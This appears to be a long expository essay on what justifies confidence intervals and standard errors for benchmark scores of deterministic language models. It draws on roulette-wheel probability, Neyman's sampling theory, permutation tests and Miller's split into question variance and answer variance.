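A person spinning the wheel cannot control the push to within 0.0025 turns per second, so the speeds spread over many bands. Someone who prefers fast spins might produce speeds near 2.5 twice as often as speeds near 1.5, with a steady increase between them. The frequency barely changes from one band to the next, so each neighbouring pair of bands contributes almost equally to red and black. Over all 200 pairs, red's share is within a tenth of a percentage point of one half. A preference for slow spins gives practically the same result. The result holds for almost any function that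 describes how often each speed occurs, which gives the method its name.

Strevens calls a wheel microconstant if every small range of speeds contains the same proportion of speeds that lead to red, and he calls that proportion the strike ratio. If a third of the wheel's sections were red, the strike ratio would be a third. A wheel that wobbled might not be microconstant.

The frequency of speeds must also change little between neighbouring bands. A machine that pushed the wheel at exactly 2.001 turns per second would get red every time. Hopf and others noted that the bands become narrower at higher speeds, so this condition gets weaker, and in the limit any distribution of speeds with a density meets it. Strevens doubts that this is relevant to a real wheel, because people don't spin wheels infinitely fast and only the speeds they actually use can affect the results.

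The standard error formula also needs independent results, which the wheel can produce too. Strevens explains that successive colours are independent if successive pairs of speeds are spread smoothly enough, even when the speeds are related. A person who tires and pushes a little more weakly each time can still produce independent colours, as long as the pushes also vary irregularly over many bands.

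### The generator that picks a model's tokens

The software that picks a model's next token works in much the same way. It usually uses a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long series of numbers that look random. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 75% and another 25%. The software takes the generator's next number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and picks the first token if the number is below 0.75 and the second otherwise.

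A toy generator with only 16 possible numbers can show this. It multiplies its last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16:

$$x_{n+1} = (5x_n + 3) \bmod 16.$$

From a seed of 7, the generator produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, passing through all 16 numbers before it returns to 7. The numbers 0 to 11 fall below 0.75 when divided by 16, so over a full cycle the software picks the first token exactly 12 times in 16, a frequency of 75%. But the seed 7 gives the same series every time.

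The seed corresponds to the speed of the wheel. A good generator turns neighbouring seeds into widely different numbers, so if the seed varies from run to run, almost any smooth distribution of seeds will select tokens in proportion to their computed probabilities. A tester who sets the same seed for every run, perhaps to make the results reproducible, is like the machine that always pushes at 2.001. The answers repeat as long as the arithmetic does, so the tester can't learn anything about answer variance from the reruns, even though the model assigns its tokens the same probabilities as before.

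The toy generator is a bad one because its numbers alternate between odd and even, which a gambler could exploit. Patterns in practical generators are far harder to detect, but no program can satisfy von Mises's condition against a gambler who has a copy of the program and the seed. In his lecture, von Mises reported that Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland had shown that, for any countable list of betting rules, there are sequences that defeat every rule on the list. This suggests a sensible standard, which is to judge randomness relative to the rules somebody might use. For an evaluation, it should be enough that the generator's patterns are unrelated to which answers are right.

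Statisticians had accepted deterministic sources of randomness long before this use. *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability* (Neyman, 1937), which set out the theory of confidence intervals, gave roulette and sampling with L. H. C. Tippett's printed tables of random numbers as examples of real random experiments. The digits at any given place in such a table are the same every time. Neyman referred readers to Hopf for a theoretical explanation of why such experiments produce stable frequencies.

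At temperature 0 the model that scored 400 out of 500 answers without using the random number generator, so the generator cannot explain the interval around its score. A generator could still have chosen the 500 items from a larger bank. If people wrote the items instead, the wheel is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that writing exam questions involves anything like the wheel's narrow alternating bands.

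### Whether these probabilities are objective

The one-half comes mostly from the wheel's mechanics, but it also depends on the distribution of speeds. Philosophers disagree about what that distribution is. If it is itself a physical probability, it needs an explanation too.

Strevens uses the speeds that actually occur. On his provisional account, red has an objective probability of one half if the wheel is microconstant with that strike ratio and if, in nearly all long series of spins, the actual speeds are spread smoothly enough. Both conditions are facts about the world, independent of anyone's beliefs. Gallow's *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance* uses the same mechanics but takes the distribution of speeds from reasonable initial beliefs. De Finetti went further and treated the whole probability as belief. Strevens replies that we must then ask which physical facts make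 such beliefs useful in science.

Strevens relies on frequencies only for the speeds, because he thinks it is a mistake to simply equate probability with frequency. He imagines an urn with equal numbers of red and white balls, from which people happen to draw red in 90% of 10,000 draws, and a country where 20 of the 200 presidents have the first name James. A simple frequentist would have to say that the probability of drawing red is 90% and the probability of a president being named James is 10%. But another 500 draws would probably give about half red, and further elections would not be particularly likely to produce presidents named James 10% of the time. Strevens concludes that a genuine probability should support claims about what would have happened in further trials.

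We can apply the same test to benchmark scores by asking whether the model would probably have scored about 80% on another 500 items written by the same method. An interval for generalized accuracy assumes that it would have scored close to that. But if the authors had kept discarding items that this model solved until its score fell to 80%, the score would mostly reflect when they stopped.

For a model's sampled tokens, the philosophical dispute has little practical effect, because all sides arrive at 75%. It matters more for the items, because nobody knows the mechanism that leads people to write one question and not another. An analyst who wants a probability there has to rely much more on assumptions or beliefs.

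### What the 95% belongs to

Neyman distinguished between quantities that are random and quantities that are fixed but unknown. He didn't know the 1,000th decimal of π, but it is a fixed number (9), so in his theory the probability that it is a 9 can only be 0 or 1. If someone picks a decimal place at random, though, the digit there is a random variable.

A deterministic model's answer to each item is fixed even if nobody has tried the item, just as the digits of π are fixed before anyone computes them. If an item is drawn at random from a large bank, whether the model solves it is still a random variable, but only because the draw is random.

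The model's accuracy over the whole bank is also a fixed number, so in Neyman's account the probability belongs to the interval, whose ends depend on which items are drawn. Once the ends have been calculated, he said, the confidence level is obviously no longer the probability that the interval contains the target, because the interval either contains it or doesn't.

He compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank will win in the long run. Learning where the ball has stopped in one game doesn't help the owner guess how the gamblers have bet. Similarly, the statistician can't tell from the calculated ends of an interval where the true value is.

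Neither a finished benchmark interval nor a finished opinion poll's interval has a 95% probability of its own, so a sceptic cannot treat this as a defect specific to intervals for deterministic models.

Neyman also pointed out that the repetitions need not be reruns of one test, or even concern the same problem. If a statistician estimates a thousand different quantities over the years, and each 95% interval rests on a correct probability law, about 950 of the intervals will contain their targets. The analyst of a deterministic model can therefore count a coding benchmark this month and a chemistry benchmark next month as two repetitions. But each interval still needs a correct probability law, and it is uncertain whether the interval for a benchmark with handwritten items has one.

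Von Mises thought that this reasoning required a "superpopulation", a collection of urns with different contents, each of which could have supplied the sample. In benchmark terms, the urns would be different models or tests, each with its own accuracy, so this is not the same as Miller's superpopulation of questions. In a footnote to the published lecture, von Mises added that Wald had pointed him to Neyman's suggestion that the urns need not come up at random. The long-run share of correct statements is the same however someone picks the urns, as long as the draws from each urn are random.

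### Which repetitions count

Even a random draw needs a fuller description than people usually give. Neyman's example was an old puzzle about the probability that a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle, if the chord is drawn at random. The answer is one half if we choose the chord's direction and its distance from the centre, with all directions and distances equally likely. It is one third if we choose the two end points separately, with all points on the circle equally likely. Neyman considered both answers correct because they belong to different experiments.

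"A random question like those in the benchmark" is just as ambiguous. Suppose the 500 questions are 100 in chemistry, of which the model solves 60, and 400 in physics, of which it solves 340. If we draw one of the 500 with equal probability, the model has an 80% chance of being right. If we toss a coin to choose the subject and then draw a question from it, the chance is 72.5%.

This is an instance of the reference-class problem, in which the probability of an event can change with the class we put it in. Von Mises accepted that one event can have several probabilities, one for each kollektiv to which it belongs. Hans Reichenbach, who also defined probability by long-run frequency, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For the next chemistry question, that would mean using the model's 60% in chemistry. But as the class narrows from chemistry to organic chemistry to a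 particular type of reaction, a benchmark soon has too few items for reliable statistics. If we keep narrowing, each item ends up in its own class, where a deterministic model succeeds with a probability of 1 or 0, and we are back at the sceptic's conclusion.

Changing to another view of probability does not remove the problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations face their own forms of it. An analyst who treats probabilities as propensities still has to say which features of the test belong to the arrangement, and one who follows de Finetti has to decide which items are exchangeable.

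The standard error changes with that decision too. It is the usual 1.8 points if each repetition draws 500 fresh questions from the same mixed source, and about 1.7 points if every repetition must include exactly 100 chemistry and 400 physics questions. If a repetition means asking a new team to write a science test, one benchmark is not enough to estimate it.

A confidence interval doesn't need fundamental indeterminism, since a spinning wheel, a printed table of random numbers and a pseudo-random generator can all supply usable probabilities without it. But the probabilities do need a source, which can be a physical process, a random draw of the items or a defensible judgement that the items are exchangeable. An analyst who can't name such a source has no basis for reading the 1.8 points as a standard error.

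## What justifies an interval when the model's answers are fixed

The simplest source of probabilities for an error bar is the evaluator's random selection of test items from a larger bank. The score then depends on which items are drawn, even though the model's answer to every item in the bank is fixed.

### Random selection by the evaluator

Suppose a deterministic model would answer six of the 10 items in a bank correctly, so its accuracy on the bank is 60%. The evaluator can test only four items and chooses them at random. There are 210 possible sets of four, and we can count how many give each score.

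| Right answers among the 4 | Score | Number of sets | Within 15 points of 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | No |
| 1 | 25% | 24 | No |
| 2 | 50% | 90 | Yes |
| 3 | 75% | 80 | Yes |
| 4 | 100% | 15 | No |

The scores from the 210 sets average exactly 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and 170 of them (81%) are within 15 points of the true accuracy. If the lottery is equally likely to pick each set, an interval of 15 points either side of the score has an 81% chance of containing the true accuracy.

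That 81% depends on how many of the ten items the model can solve, which the evaluator doesn't know. If it could solve only five, the same interval would contain its accuracy in 100 of the 210 draws, or 48%. To be safe, the interval can extend 40 points either side, which is wide enough to contain the true accuracy in at least 95% of draws however many items the model can solve. That interval is nearly useless, since four items contain little information, but it requires no assumption about the model or the items.

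Neyman (1934) proposed the name "confidence interval" in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* and made this kind of guarantee the test of a good sampling method. He called a method representative only if its intervals keep their error rate below a chosen limit "whatever the unknown properties of the population". Random sampling met this standard. The alternative was purposive selection, in which an investigator picks units that make the sample match the population on known characteristics. According to Brewer, the International Statistical Institute had accepted both methods in 1925.

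Neyman's main example of purposive selection came from the Italian census of 1921. The authorities were about to destroy the original records, and the statisticians Gini and Galvani wanted to keep a sample of about 15% for future research. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts to match the national averages of seven characteristics. The sample matched those seven averages well enough, but the averages of other characteristics often differed from the national ones, and statistics other than averages were even further off.

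People who curate benchmarks often work as Gini and Galvani did, balancing subjects and difficulty levels until the test resembles the field it is meant to cover. The result may well be a better test than a small random draw. Neyman objected that nobody can calculate the accuracy of a sample chosen this way. Gini and Galvani's method assumed a linear relation between known and unknown characteristics, and only an extensive enquiry could have tested that assumption. Neyman granted that purposive selection sometimes gives perfect results, but he attributed them to the investigator's intuition and good luck. He wrote in a footnote that without random variation or random sampling there is "no room for probabilities, for standard errors".

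His own survey of Polish workers shows the alternative. He advised dividing the country into 113 regions and drawing census districts at random within each, for a total of 1,621 out of 123,383 districts. Before the full census results were available for comparison, he could calculate that the error in the actuarial tables would not exceed 4.5%, with a 1% risk of being wrong. An AI evaluator could copy the design by collecting a large bank of items, sorting it by subject and drawing at random within each subject.

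*Sample survey theory and methods* credits Neyman's paper with laying the foundations of design-based inference, in which the probabilities come from the investigator's random selection. This inference applies only to the list the investigator drew from. If a team writes 1,000 items and randomly selects 500, the sample supports a claim about those 1,000 but not about questions the team never thought of.

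### Counting draws instead of assigning probabilities

We could fill in the table of 210 sets without probability, which we introduced only with the lottery. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) develops this reasoning into an alternative to the usual theory of machine learning.

The usual theory assumes a true probability distribution, a fixed law that generates both past and future data. Höltgen and Williamson argue that no such law exists, and that pretending otherwise does harm when the data are about people. Part of their argument is that the supposed law depends on choices that could easily have been different, such as whether a law describing the whole US population covers 10 years or 20. They trained models to predict income from census data, some on one year and others on four years including that one. In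 the four largest states, changing the training period shifted about a tenth of the tuned models' predictions by at least 10 points but hardly changed accuracy.

They also imagine a lender whose records contain only three people with very high incomes and otherwise favourable profiles, two of whom defaulted. A distribution built from these records would put the risk for such people at two thirds. A sensible lender would not want a model to learn that figure, because one or two more customers could change it a lot. The theory also treats past and future cases as repeated draws from the same distribution, but the cases a lender has already seen will not come up again.

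A defender of the usual theory might reply that models do learn patterns that hold up on new data, and that only a stable law could explain this. Höltgen and Williamson answer with a theorem about a finite set of data. Take $l + k$ data points, use $l$ of them for training and leave the other $k$ aside, with $k$ at least as large as $l$. Now consider every possible way of choosing the $l$ points. For each choice, and for each prediction rule in some family, compare the rule's error rate on the training points with its error rate on the rest. The share of choices in which any rule's two error rates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is less than

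$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 l/4},$$

where $h$ measures how flexible the family of rules is, and $l$ must be larger than $2/\varepsilon$. As $l$ grows, the exponential term shrinks much faster than the rest of the expression grows, so large discrepancies become rare among the possible choices.

The bound is loose because it has to allow for training, which searches all the rules for the one that best fits the data. For the least flexible kind of family, with $h = 1$, and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, it drops below 5% only with nearly 6,000 training examples. An evaluator tests a single model whose answers are already fixed, and can count the possible samples of items directly. Suppose a bank has 1,000 items and the model can solve 800 of them. There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to choose 500 items, and about 95% of these give a score within 2.5 percentage points of 80%.

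Counting of this kind is older than machine learning. Neyman pointed to a paper by L. March that reduced many classical theorems of probability to the theory of combinations, almost without mentioning probabilities.

The evaluator, however, has only one set. In the small example, 40 of the 210 sets give a score more than 15 points out, and the evaluator can't tell from that count whether their set is one of the 40. A lottery makes every set equally likely to be chosen. Without one, the evaluator has to assume that the set is typical. If the benchmark's author chose four items that looked hard, and they were the four the model can't solve, the score is 0%, even though 81% of the possible sets would have given a score within 15 points.

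Höltgen and Williamson say that giving every draw the same probability is an additional assumption. Their theorem removes the need for a law that generates the data, but anyone who applies it to a benchmark must assume something about how the items were selected. This is still progress, because a benchmark's developers know how they selected the items, while nobody can inspect a hypothetical law.

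In the current version of their paper, which they list under FAccT 2026, a computing conference on fairness and accountability, Höltgen and Williamson accept probability distributions as a useful idealisation for gambling devices and pseudo-random generators. They add in a footnote that their argument mainly concerns data about people and may not all apply to language, since many languages may be stable enough to make the usual assumption harmless. Their argument about arbitrary choices seems to apply to benchmarks better than their argument about individuals, since whether "graduate-level science questions" includes engineering is as much a matter of choice as whether a period lasts 10 years or 20.

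### Assuming a model for the untested items

An evaluator who can't draw items at random may instead use model-based inference, which assumes a statistical model that connects the tested items to the untested ones. The most common form assumes a superpopulation, as Miller's formula does. Deming and Stephan treated a complete census in much the same way.

The statistician Richard Royall argued in 1970 for basing inference on a statistical model of the population rather than on random selection. In his approach, the sampled part of the population is known, so the analyst only has to predict the rest. Suppose a benchmark's developers wrote 1,000 items and released 500 that they chose by hand, and a deterministic AI model solved 400 of these. Assume that each item independently has the same unknown probability of being one the AI model can solve. The best prediction is then that it would solve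 80% of the unreleased items, and the standard error for its score on all 1,000 items is about 1.3 points.

A random release would have given the same 1.3 points, but that figure would be wrong only if the evaluator had made a mistake in the draw. Because the figure rests on a statistical model instead, it could also be wrong if the released questions differ from the unreleased ones in some way that affects the score, as they would if the hardest questions had been held back.

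Under a statistical model of the population, the best sample may not be random. Royall considered populations in which the quantity of interest is roughly proportional to a known size and varies more among large units. If that description is exactly right, the most informative sample consists of the largest units. This is an advantage when data are expensive, but the investigator then has no small units on which to check the description.

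Morris Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping criticized this reliance on models in 1983. They constructed an artificial population whose departure from a plausible model was so slight that it would often be undetectable in a sample. Intervals based on the model contained the true value less often than they should have.

The same thing can happen with a benchmark. Suppose half of the questions in a very large population are short and half are long, and a deterministic model solves 80% of the short ones and 76% of the long ones, so its overall accuracy is 78%. Because long questions cost more to run, an evaluator tests 450 short and 50 long ones and assumes that length makes no difference. The expected score is then 79.6%. The evaluator would usually not notice the 4-point gap between short and long questions, because with only 50 long ones its standard error is about 6 points. With these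 500 questions, the interval extends 3.5 points either side of the score and usually still contains the true 78%. With ten times as many questions in the same proportions, it shrinks to about 1.1 points either side and usually misses 78%.

Hansen and his colleagues accepted the use of statistical models to design an efficient sample or choose an estimator, provided that the interval's validity came from random selection. An AI evaluator with a large bank of questions can follow that advice, but someone given a finished benchmark of 500 curated items has to choose between relying on a statistical model and reporting no interval for generalized accuracy.

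### Treating a fixed program as a random function

Engineers faced the problem of fixed answers long before language models existed. A program that simulates airflow over a wing gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Running it may take hours, so engineers run it on a few inputs and estimate the output for the others. Repeating a run doesn't measure the uncertainty in those estimates.

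Jerome Sacks, William Welch, Toby Mitchell and Henry Wynn set out a solution in 1989, in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*. They treated the program's unknown output as if it were one realisation of a random function. In its simplest form the model is

$$Y(x) = \mu + Z(x),$$

where $Y(x)$ is the output for input $x$, $\mu$ is an overall average, and $Z(x)$ is a random departure from that average with standard deviation $\sigma$. Departures at similar inputs are correlated, so a run at one input also gives information about its neighbours.

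Suppose that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are known and the engineers have tested one input. If the correlation between its output and the output at some untested input is $\rho$, the remaining standard deviation at the untested input is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

At the tested input, $\rho$ is 1 and the uncertainty is zero because the program is deterministic. At a correlation of 0.9 the remaining uncertainty is 0.44σ, and at 0.5 it is 0.87σ. Far from any tested input, the correlation approaches zero and the uncertainty approaches the full σ. These probabilities describe what the engineers don't yet know about the program, not any randomness in it.

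The approach suits a deterministic language model in principle, because it justifies a non-zero interval without assuming that reruns would differ. It also shows that Miller's formula leaves out correlations between questions. If those correlations are all zero, one answer gives information about other questions only through the overall average, and the standard error for the 500-item benchmark is again 1.8 points. If some of the questions closely resemble each other, the 500 together contain less information than 500 unrelated ones, and the true uncertainty is larger.

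The correlations are hard to choose. Wing angles and air speeds have natural distances, and the engineers can expect a small change of angle to have a small effect on the output. Exam questions have no equally obvious distance between them. Changing one word can turn a question that a model solves into one that it doesn't, even though the two versions are nearly identical by most measures of textual similarity. An analyst could estimate the correlations from the model's results on many groups of related questions, but a typical benchmark doesn't contain such groups.

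### Random assignment when every case is observed

Economists often have data on an entire population, such as all 50 US states, and report standard errors anyway. In *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) ask what those standard errors could mean. A later version appeared in *Econometrica* in 2020.

Their answer depends on the question. Suppose someone asks whether average earnings are higher in states whose minimum wage exceeds the federal one. With data on all 50 states, the difference is known exactly and its standard error should be zero. If the question is instead how much a higher minimum wage changes earnings, half of the relevant data are missing. Each state would have one level of earnings with the higher minimum wage and another without it, and nobody can observe both, so the effect remains uncertain even with data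 on every state.

The same reasoning applies to a deterministic model. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a new prompt changes accuracy on 500 particular items but can run each item only once. The evaluator randomly assigns 250 items to the new prompt and the other 250 to the old one. Unknown to the evaluator, the model would solve 350 items under either prompt, 50 only under the new one, 25 only under the old one, and 75 under neither. The true accuracies are therefore 80% for the new prompt and 75% for the old one, a difference of 5 points.

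The estimated effect depends on which items happened to get which prompt. Abadie and colleagues use a formula that goes back to Neyman's work on experiments:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{v_{\text{new}}}{250} + \frac{v_{\text{old}}}{250} - \frac{v_{\text{effect}}}{500}.$$

Here $v_{\text{new}}$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ are the variances of the item scores under the new and the old prompt, each divided by the number of items assigned to that prompt. The last term divides $v_{\text{effect}}$, the variance of the prompt's effect from item to item, by the total number of items. An effect is 1, 0 or −1. With the variances from the example,

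$$\sqrt{\frac{0.160}{250} + \frac{0.188}{250} - \frac{0.148}{500}} \approx 0.033,$$

so the standard error is 3.3 points, although the evaluator has tested every item of interest and every answer is fixed. The evaluator can't calculate the last term from the data, because no item shows its result under both prompts. Leaving it out gives 3.7 points, which errs on the side of caution. Abadie and colleagues show that the standard errors economists commonly report are conservative in the same way in large samples.

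An evaluator who can do 1,000 runs can test both prompts on all 500 items, and then knows that the effect on these items is exactly 5 points, with no standard error. Economists studying the minimum wage can't do this, because a state can't have two minimum wages at once. AI researchers face the same limitation when the cases are people, as in a randomized safety trial where each participant works either with a model's help or without it.

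Random assignment doesn't require random selection, so the 3.3 points are valid even for a hand-picked benchmark, as long as the claim is about the prompt's effect on its 500 items. Extending the claim to other items requires an assumption about how the items were selected. Abadie and colleagues warn that reporting a standard error out of habit forces researchers to treat a superpopulation as the object of interest, whether or not they care about one.

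### Significance levels without chance

A significance level is normally the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if chance alone were at work. Freedman and Lane, in *Significance Testing in a Nonstochastic Setting*, give it a meaning that doesn't involve chance. They also published a journal article on the idea in 1983.

Their example is graduate admissions in one department of the University of California, Berkeley, for 1973–4. The department accepted 54 of 191 men (28%) and 94 of 393 women (24%), and the standard test gives a significance level of 0.26. But these were all the applicants, not a sample, and nobody had assigned their sex at random, so it is hard to say what the 0.26 could be a probability of.

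Freedman and Lane suggest considering other ways of dividing the same 584 people into two groups. We could separate left-handers from right-handers, split people by surname, or divide them arbitrarily. Most such divisions have nothing to do with admissions. About a quarter of all possible divisions produce a larger test statistic than the division by sex. The difference between men and women is therefore unremarkable, at least before anyone looks at qualifications. If only one division in a thousand had produced a larger value, it would have been hard to dismiss the difference as a fluke.

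The arithmetic is the same as in the ordinary test, but the significance level now describes the data. Vokey (1998), in *Statistics without probability*, similarly presents significance testing to psychologists as a question of how typical a result is. R. A. Fisher came close to this reading in 1936, when he explained a comparison of the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen by imagining the measurements on cards, shuffled and dealt into two new groups. According to Freedman and Lane, however, Fisher considered it essential that the men were random samples from their two countries. Freedman and Lane dropped that requirement.

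The method works well for comparing two deterministic models on a fixed benchmark. In the earlier example, Model A alone solved 60 items and Model B alone solved 50. If we relabel the results on those 110 items in every possible way, assigning each item to either A or B, about 39% of the relabellings give a split at least as uneven as 60 to 50. Arbitrary relabelling often produces a lead as large as A's, so a reader has little reason to look for an explanation of it, such as a difference in training.

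The 39% describes how the lead compares with the rearrangements. It doesn't give a range for either model's accuracy on new questions, which people also want from an error bar. Getting that range would require an assumption about how the new questions relate to the old ones.

### Whether an imagined population supports any conclusion

In 1995, Richard Berk, Bruce Western and Robert Weiss gave the name "apparent populations" to datasets that cannot be collected again, such as a complete set of countries over some period. Sociologists routinely calculated standard errors for such data, as though the cases were a random sample from a larger population. Berk and his colleagues doubted that this made sense and suggested a Bayesian analysis instead, in which probabilities express uncertainty about the quantities of interest.

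Freedman and Lane are harsher, writing that Fisher's hypothetical infinite population takes investigators into a "fantasy world" that is often harder to understand than the original problem. Treating the 584 applicants as a sample of all possible applicants provides no way to calculate meaningful probabilities, because neither the population nor the sampling procedure is sharply defined.

This objection applies to many benchmark intervals. An analyst who calls 500 items a sample of "all similar questions" has usually not said what counts as similar or how the items were sampled, so it is hard to describe an observation that could show the analyst is wrong.

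But a team with a written procedure can produce another 500 benchmark questions, whereas nobody can produce another set of countries with the same history. The team can therefore partly test the assumption that the questions behave like draws from an imagined population. Suppose the deterministic model scored 80% on the original 500 questions and is then run on 500 new ones. If both sets behave like independent draws from the same source, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points and should be less than 5 points about 95% of the time. A fall of 10 points would be strong evidence that the assumption is false, or that something else, such as leaked questions, had raised the original score.

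A successful check proves less, because agreement within 5 points is compatible with a real difference of 2 or 3 points, and the result applies only to questions written by that procedure. A new team with different tastes might still write a harder test.

Analysts can also check part of the assumption without new questions. Suppose again that the model solved 60 of 100 chemistry items and 340 of 400 physics items. We can follow Freedman and Lane and divide the 500 results into groups of 100 and 400 in every possible way. Fewer than one division in a million gives a gap as large as the one between the subjects. An analyst who had assumed that subject makes no difference would have to drop that assumption and specify what share of the population is chemistry. But checking the existing items can't reveal what the benchmark leaves out.

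The critics seem right to object when the population is undefined, but too pessimistic when it is well defined. A superpopulation supports the conclusion that if new items relate to the old ones in the stated way, the model's accuracy on them probably lies in this range. The usefulness of that conclusion depends on how precisely the condition is stated and whether anyone has tried to refute it. Höltgen and Williamson similarly urge researchers to say concretely how validation data relate to the cases a model will later be applied to.

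The table compares the justifications for a typical curated benchmark, meaning a finished set of items that experts wrote or selected by hand.

| Justification | What it assumes | Does a typical curated benchmark meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of items | The evaluator drew the items from a listed bank with known probabilities | Rarely, judging by the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed |
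| Counting possible draws | There is a definite bank, and the set in hand is a typical draw from it | Usually not. Most benchmarks have no listed bank, and hand-picking gives no assurance that the set is typical |
| Superpopulation model | Untested items behave like the tested ones in a stated way | Possibly. New items written by the same procedure can test this, but few evaluators have them |
| Random function | The analyst knows how strongly results on similar questions are correlated | Not usually. There is no agreed distance between questions |
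| Random assignment | The evaluator assigned prompts or other conditions to items at random | Not by default, but easy to arrange. The result covers only the effect on the tested items |
| Rearranging the results | The rearrangements are a sensible standard of comparison | Often, for comparing models or subjects. It gives no range for accuracy on new items |

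## Calculating the interval from sampled questions and answers

If an evaluator wants to estimate generalized accuracy and has a reason to treat the items as independent draws from a larger population, the interval has to account for variation in which items are drawn and, unless the model is deterministic, in how the model answers each item. Much of the current practice comes from Miller, who showed how to apply formulas already standard in other sciences to language models.

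### Question variance and answer variance

Let $x$ be the model's expected score on an item, averaged over all the answers it might give. Its score on that item in a single run is

$$s = x + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the luck of the run. If the model solves an item 70% of the time, $x$ is 0.7, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 after a right answer and −0.7 after a wrong one. On every item, easy or hard, $\varepsilon$ averages zero over many runs. It is therefore uncorrelated with $x$, and the variances add:

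$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2].$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the question variance, which is large when some items are much harder for the model than others. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$ on a single item, and its average over the items, $\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]$, is the answer variance. The standard error is calculated from the total variance as before.

For right-or-wrong items with one answer each, the total depends only on the mean score $m$. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the mean of the squares is also $m$. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which gives

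$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = m - m^2 = m(1-m).$$

The model's consistency does not affect the total variance, which is the sum of the answer variance and the question variance. The answer variance on one item is $x(1-x)$, which averages $m - \mathrm{E}[x^2]$ over the items. The question variance is $\mathrm{E}[x^2] - m^2$. For a given $m$, a more consistent model has a larger $\mathrm{E}[x^2]$, which lowers the answer variance and raises the question variance by the same amount.

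Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 80%. The first is deterministic and always solves the same 80% of items, so its variance of 0.16 is all question variance. The second has an 80% chance of solving each item, so its variance of 0.16 is all answer variance. If each model answers 500 items once and scores 80%, both scores have a standard error of 1.8 points. An evaluator can therefore calculate the error bar without knowing whether the model would give the same answers again.

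The two models' standard errors are no longer equal if the evaluator collects ten answers to each item. The deterministic model's stays at 1.8 points, while the other model's falls to about 0.6. They also differ if the evaluator is estimating benchmark accuracy, because only answer variance contributes to the standard error in that case.

Tests that give partial credit need the general variance formula. The square of a score between 0 and 1 is never larger than the score, so $m(1-m)$ is an upper limit on the variance. Miller points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used $m(1-m)$ even for partial-credit scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

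### What lowering the temperature does

Miller uses two invented true/false tests to show why setting the temperature to 0 can fail to make a score more precise. In both, the model answers with a single token, and its probability of being right varies evenly across the items, from 0 to 1 in one test and from 1/3 to 1 in the other. At temperature 0, the model therefore gets every item right on which that probability was above one half and gets the rest wrong.

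| Test and temperature | Mean score | Question variance | Answer variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from 0 to 1, temperature 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| The same test, temperature 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Probabilities from 1/3 to 1, temperature 1 | 2/3 | 1/27 | 5/27 | 2/9 |
| The same test, temperature 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

On the test where the probability of a correct answer ranges from 0 to 1 across items, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 turns all of the answer variance into question variance. With 500 items and one answer each, the standard error is 2.2 points at either temperature. Collecting many answers per item can reduce it to about 1.3 points at temperature 1, but not at temperature 0, where every answer to an item is the same.

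On the other test the mean score also rises, from 67% to 75%, so the tester is now measuring a different quantity. The total variance falls slightly, but the part that averaging repeated answers can't remove grows about fivefold. (Miller's text says 1/4 of items are solved at temperature 0, but this is a slip, since he gives the mean as 3/4.) Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance. A tester who wants to know how the model performs at temperature 0 should still test it there.

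The same exchange appears in real results from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, in which Sida Wang of Meta compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer variance was larger than question variance at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but their total was about the same.

### Averaging several answers to each item

If the model answers each item $K$ times, the evaluator can average the answers and use

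$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}}.$$

In Miller's example with probabilities from 0 to 1, sampling two answers per item reduces the variance of the score by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the question variance remains. When a model answers in one token, the evaluator can use the probability of the right token as the item's score instead of sampling several answers, which removes the answer variance. This doesn't work for models that reason at length before answering.

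To calculate the standard error, the evaluator divides the variance of the $n$ item averages by $n$ and takes the square root. The common mistake is to divide by the total number of answers, $nK$.

With only a few answers per question, the question averages still vary partly by chance, so their variance overstates the question variance by $\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]/K$, where $K$ is the number of answers per question. An evaluator who wants to report the two variances separately has to estimate this excess and subtract it. Wang tested the correction on comparisons between models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem. With five answers per problem and no correction, the typical error in the estimated question variance was 70%, even after he resampled the problems to make a set of 2,000.

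The average can also be the wrong thing to compare. Wang imagines one model that solves each problem on 10% of attempts, and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as it can for formal proofs, repeated attempts will eventually let the first model solve every problem, while the second will still solve only half.

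### Grouping related items

Many benchmarks contain related items, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Suppose 500 items come in 50 groups of ten, and a model gets each group either all right or all wrong. The evaluator then has only 50 independent results, and at a score of 80% the standard error is 5.7 points, instead of the 1.8 points it would be if all 500 items were independent.

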